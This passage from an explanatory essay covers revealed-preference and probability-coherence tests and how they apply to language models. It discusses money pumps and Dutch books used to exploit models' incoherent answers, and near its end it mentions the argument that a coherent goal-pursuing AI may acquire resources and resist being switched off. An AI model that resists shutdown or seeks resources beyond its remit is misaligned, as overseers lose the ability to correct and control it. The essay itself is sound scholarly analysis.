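Suppose the buyer of (4, 8) later has 5 tokens at prices (2, 1) and buys (2, 1). Both times she bought more of the expensive payoff, and the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Her choices satisfy GARP, since (4, 8) would have cost 16 tokens the second time. But each time she could have spent less by swapping the two payoffs. Her earlier choice makes sense only if she thinks the second account is more likely to pay, and her later choice only if she thinks the first account is.

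To score near misses, Andrews proposes multiplying the larger payoff in each pair by a fraction and dropping the pair if that payoff is no longer the larger one. Here the score is 0.5, because each larger payoff is twice the smaller one. He reports that nobody appears to have run this kind of test on a language model.

Violating this condition isn't always a mistake. A homeowner may want more money if her house floods than if it doesn't, but the condition assumes that a dollar is equally useful in both cases. It also rules out a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which some people would consider prudent.

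### Betting against stated probabilities

A tester can also ask for probabilities directly. In his 1937 coherence theorem, Bruno de Finetti considered a person who will take either side of any bet at the probabilities she states. He proved that some set of bets would guarantee her a loss if and only if her stated probabilities do not fit any probability distribution.

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. A trader sells her both for 1.20 dollars. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had given each a 40% chance, the trader could have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected a dollar. Andrews measures the incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked,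 which is 10 cents in both cases.

This tests only whether the stated probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone in a desert who predicts a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day is coherent but badly wrong. Her choices may also reflect different beliefs from the ones she states. Andrews cites several studies that found incoherent probabilities in language models, including models that reasoned at length before answering. One of these also found that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

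### Why a score must name its standard

All three purchase records in this table satisfy GARP. The mirrored CCEI and e* assume equal odds.

| Purchases | CCEI | Mirrored CCEI | e* | Subjective expected utility with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) at prices (1, 2) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | Passes |
| (4, 8) at prices (1, 2), then (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | Fails |
| (12, 4) at prices (1, 2), then (5, 5) at prices (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | Fails |

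Which of the first and third records does better depends on the test, so the standards can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict. A tester who reports that an agent is "95% coherent" should therefore say which standard the figure uses and whether the agent knew the odds.

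## What a pass or a failure says about an agent's coherence

A consistency score describes a record of choices, but people usually want to conclude more from it. They may take a pass as evidence that the agent is maximizing something, or a failure as evidence that it is confused and will lose money. Some also expect more capable AI systems to become more consistent. Each inference needs assumptions that the test can't check.

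### Orderly choices without a maximizer

A chooser can pass a GARP test just by following a habit, such as always spending half the budget on each good. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker showed that a group's purchases can look just as orderly when its members follow no rule.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers have 20 dollars each and pick points at random from their budget lines. At prices (1, 2), the line runs from (20, 0) to (0, 10), so they buy about (10, 5) on average. At prices (2, 1), they buy about (5, 10). As a group they buy less of whatever becomes more expensive because the budget line has moved. Their average purchase always splits the money about equally between the two goods, so it satisfies GARP almost exactly on any set of budgets, even though nearly all of the individual shoppers would fail a test of 25 budgets.

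Becker concluded that orderly market demand doesn't require rational households. By the same reasoning, averaging choices before testing them can make inconsistent choices look consistent. The capuchins passed a test of their average choices over many sessions, and a tester who averaged a language model's answers over 100 runs could find near-perfect consistency even if the answers were random.

Even when an individual passes, the test doesn't show what that individual was aiming for. The economists who chose corner bundles were avoiding embarrassment, and a model that splits every grocery budget in half may have no aim beyond finishing the task.

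Economists can reply that they can predict and evaluate a person's choices as long as some utility function fits them, even if nothing inside the person maximizes it. Suppose a shopper bought (10, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 10) at prices (2, 1), and now has 15 dollars at prices (1, 1). She can just afford either of her old bundles. If she bought (12, 3) instead, she would contradict her first purchase, when she spent 20 dollars on (10, 5) and could have had (12, 3) for 18. The same reasoning rules out every bundle with more than 10 or fewer than 5 units of the first good. Without GARP, she could buy anywhere between 0 and 15 units of that good. GARP narrows this to between 5 and 10, whether she calculates or follows a habit.

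This reply works as long as the chooser keeps behaving in the same way. A utility function fitted to GPT-3.5's choices on the standard budget test would have predicted its choices badly once the researchers reworded the prices. Evaluation also requires assuming that the choices reflect what is good for the chooser. If the shopper splits her money out of habit, the fitted function describes the habit, and a higher value may not make her better off. Buchanan and Foster make a related point about language models. Someone who delegates investment decisions to a model also gives authority to the model's preferences, and it is an open question whether those preferences persist when the model deliberates or faces other economic decisions.

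### When a contradiction is not a mistake

A failure may mean only that the chooser's tastes or needs changed between choices, as when a monkey has just drunk grape juice. The economist Amartya Sen made a more fundamental objection in 1993, arguing that nobody can judge consistency without knowing what the chooser is trying to achieve.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) adapt Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. The guest takes nothing when the fruit basket reaches him with one apple in it, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. His choices violate contraction consistency, as the film recommendations often did, because removing the second apple reverses his preference between an apple and nothing. Yet in both cases he wants the same thing, an apple that isn't the last one.

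Budgets can have the same effect when prices carry information. Suppose a woman has 20 dollars to spend on glasses of two wines. She knows little about wine and assumes the more expensive one is better. She buys (4, 8) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 4) at prices (2, 1). Her CCEI is 0.80, although she followed the same sensible rule both times.

An animal's future prospects, which explained the hungry bird's reversal, can also make cyclic choices sensible. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), whose work Arkes and colleagues describe, modelled an animal foraging in winter. The animal uses 1 unit of energy per period, can store up to 40, and dies if it runs out.

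| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units | Chance of being killed | Average change in reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.1 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.5 |

With reserves between 15 and 38, the animal survives best if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. This cycle makes sense if the animal will face the same two patches again. An animal choosing between A and C can stay in A, the safe patch, for longer, because C will quickly rebuild its reserves if they run low. An animal that has only A and B has to start rebuilding sooner.

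All these contradictions disappear if we describe the options in more detail. The guest prefers an apple to nothing, but would rather have nothing than take the last apple. The wine drinker distinguishes a cheap glass of each wine from an expensive one, so her two purchases involve four different goods and no longer conflict.

A fine enough description of the goods can make any behaviour consistent. If apples bought on Monday and apples bought on Tuesday count as different goods, nobody could have bought Tuesday's apples on Monday, so no purchase can contradict another. Random choosers then always pass, and the test has no power.

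The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes should count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Leaving the next guest without fruit is such a difference, but the day of the week usually isn't. The rule is sensible, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, so it supports Sen's claim that choices alone can't show whether an agent is coherent.

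A tester can still limit the excuses for a failure by deciding in advance how to describe the options and by testing what each excuse predicts. If the guest left the last apple out of politeness, he should take it once he learns that everyone else has had one. If the wine drinker was using price to judge quality, she should stop following the prices once she has tasted both wines.

With language models, the problem arises whenever a change of wording or order changes the answer. A model that always picks option A can be called consistent if we assume it prefers whatever has that label, but an investor who wants the better portfolio could still reasonably object. Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first, describing it in several ways, and counting contradictory answers as violations. The tester then has to make sure that the descriptions are equivalent. *From Prompts to Posteriors*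 (2026) includes a similar check for probabilities, because the axioms of probability don't constrain a model that attaches probabilities to descriptions instead of the events they describe.

### The money-pump argument

Many philosophers defend consistency by pointing to the consequences of being inconsistent. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes this pattern of argument, in which an attitude is irrational if it leads to choices with some undesirable feature, such as a sure loss.

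Gustafsson (2022) gives the standard example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. She now has A again but less money, and the trades can be repeated.

The obvious objection is that she would see this coming. Gustafsson agrees that foresight blocks the standard version, but argues that other versions work even against people who plan ahead. For instance, suppose a trader announces three offers in advance:

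1. She can pay 1 dollar to keep A and end the trading.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, which also ends the trading.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

She knows she would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. So the second offer is effectively a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a dollar. If A is worth over a dollar more to her than B, she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

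She could escape by deciding at the start to refuse everything and sticking to the plan. But she would have to turn down C at the end, even though she prefers it to what she has. Gustafsson argues that this kind of resoluteness has serious problems when spelled out.

### Evidence that incoherence costs people

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that people lose money this way. They found 107 articles on money pumps or Dutch books and intransitivity, but none showed that a trader had repeatedly exploited someone's cyclic preferences.

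Arkes and colleagues also looked at preference reversals, where people choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, but values A at 3 dollars and B at 5. A trader sells her B for 5 dollars, swaps it for A, and then buys A from her for 3. She ends up with no ticket and 2 dollars less. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether such reversals left people worse off.

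In those four studies, people mostly learned to avoid the loss:

- In one, 33% of choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5% after the ninth.
- In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.
- In a third, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds.
- In the fourth, the reversals did not become rarer, but the average cost of each fell by 39%.

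Arkes and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who did not. In a study of 125 academics, mostly economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with accuracy. Arkes and colleagues conclude that consistency can't be a universal standard of rationality.

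They acknowledge, however, that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Few researchers had looked, and those who found no cost may have had trouble publishing. The trading experiments also give the money-pump argument some support. People lost money on reversals until they stopped making them, and real money pumps may be hard to find partly because people stop after the first few losses.

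Inconsistent choices may also reduce a household's wealth. In the Dutch study, households with more consistent decision makers had more wealth, though the study could not show that consistency was the cause.

A GARP test does not measure exactly what a trader could exploit, either. Every violation gives a trader a possible profit, which the money pump index measures, but some people who pass are also exploitable. In Polisson and Quah's example, a shopper with a perfect score spent 10 dollars on two bundles that would have cost 8 if she had bought each at the other's prices. A trader with access to both sets of prices could have supplied her and kept the difference. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* gives the condition that rules this out. The shopper must act as if maximizing

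U(x) − p·x

on every occasion, where U is a well-behaved utility function and p·x is what she spends. This means that a dollar is always worth the same to her, which is much stricter than GARP.

### Exploiting language models

In 2025, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed that language models' inconsistent answers can be exploited in the same ways. As Andrews describes their work, one can build money pumps from the models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities. Chadwick and colleagues also suggest correcting the models' outputs afterwards to reduce the problem.

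In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, and measured incoherence as the largest profit that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. The models were less coherent when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

How much harm this does depends on the stakes. A guaranteed profit of 10 cents per dollar is trivial on a one-dollar bet but serious on a million-dollar bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no matter because a trader can multiply any sure profit by raising all the stakes. Measuring the profit per dollar staked is more useful for comparing models. Neither measure predicts actual losses, because a trader would also have to find the contradiction and persuade the model, or whoever runs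 it, to accept the bets.

The subjects in the trading experiments learned within a few rounds, but a model with fixed weights starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier losses unless its operator supplies one. This may make models easier to exploit than people. However, the operator can add a program that checks for cycles before the model trades, which is harder to do for a person.

### Will capable agents become coherent?

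Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to act as expected-utility maximizers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the same in several later essays. An agent can waste resources even if no trader exploits it. Suppose an agent has two projects, and an extra hour of computing produces 5 units of what it wants in the first but only 1 in the second. Moving an hour from the second to the first gains 4 units, so the current split is wasteful. Developers who want better results have a reason to remove such waste, and so does an agent that can modify itself. Removing it makes the agent behave more like a maximizer.

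This matters for AI risk because an agent that steadily pursues a goal in the world may have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, one of the main replies to coherence arguments, Elliott Thornley considers them a moderately important part of the basic case that AI threatens human survival.

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that being a utility maximizer, by itself, implies almost nothing about behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other. This is the problem of fine descriptions again. Defenders of the argument can reply that they mean agents with goals about things like money or computing power, which such agents really can waste. That is fair, but an agent can be coherent without having such goals, so one needs a separate reason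 to expect them.

Thornley replies that the theorems the argument relies on do not exist. They would have to prove that any agent who can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that preferences satisfying certain axioms have an expected-utility representation, but not that an agent who violates the axioms will lose anything.

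The main gap is completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off. It can avoid this, even with incomplete preferences, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

There are also good arguments that violating the axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation. Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, though only an "almost" money pump for continuity. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that an agent is immune to a generalized money pump exactly when it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than continuity. These formal links between exploitation and the axioms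 depend on which trades one allows and how the agent plans for them.

An agent with incomplete preferences can also miss gains without anyone exploiting it. Suppose it rejects any trade that would leave it with fewer apples or fewer oranges. It refuses to give up 1 orange for 2 apples, and later refuses to give up 1 apple for 2 oranges. Together, the two trades would have given it an extra apple and an extra orange. If it had known about both offers in advance, it could have accepted both without deciding how many apples an orange is worth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well advanced agents will foresee their options. Thornley is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems alone, but agents could still face pressure to remove this kind of waste.

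### What budget tests can contribute

Budget tests bear on only a small part of this dispute because they check whether choices within one task are consistent. A model could pass separate tests on groceries, retirement portfolios and working time without pursuing any goal that connects them. Its choice on one budget also has no effect on the next, so it has no chance to plan for the long run during the test. A failure is also limited evidence about long-term goals, since someone can be careless with experimental tokens and still pursue a career for 30 years.

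A more relevant test would give an agent a long project with several uses for the same scarce resource. If the agent spends 30 minutes to save a dollar in one part of the project but won't spend 5 minutes to save a dollar in another, it could save the same money in less time. A tester could then check whether more capable agents waste less.

Evidence on whether more capable models are more coherent is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, but Andrews cites later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) that still found substantial incoherence. Bini, Cong and colleagues compared models on tasks from behavioural economics and found that advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models became more like people, but not necessarily more rational.

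### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the word "incoherent" for something different. They ask a model the same question many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if the answers are right on average but scattered.

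This measure can give the opposite verdict from GARP. Suppose the correct answer is to spend 10 of 20 dollars on each good, both at prices (1, 2) and at prices (2, 1). In every run, one model buys (4, 8) at the first prices and (8, 4) at the second. It fails GARP because each time it could have bought the other bundle for 16 dollars. Another model spends 16 dollars on the first good at both sets of prices in half of its runs, and 4 dollars in the other half. It passes GARP in every run, but this measure rates the first model as more coherent.

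| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the first good | 4, then 16, in every run | Always 16 in half the runs, always 4 in the others |
| Bias² | 36 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 36 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 1 |
| CCEI of each run | 0.80 | 1 |

The first model makes the same contradictory choices every time. The second is perfectly consistent within each run, but its preferences change between runs. Bias also has to be defined relative to a correct answer, which GARP does not require.

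Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, but they were about as accurate as the short ones.

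Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

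Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the idea that capability automatically brings coherence.

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model's behaviour becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. Variance may also be easier to reduce than bias. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers, so averaging four would cut it from 2 to 0.5 and error-incoherence to 33%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini, but point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

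The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched them well. The results therefore can't show how often training gives a model the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models become more capable, because other sources of error would shrink.
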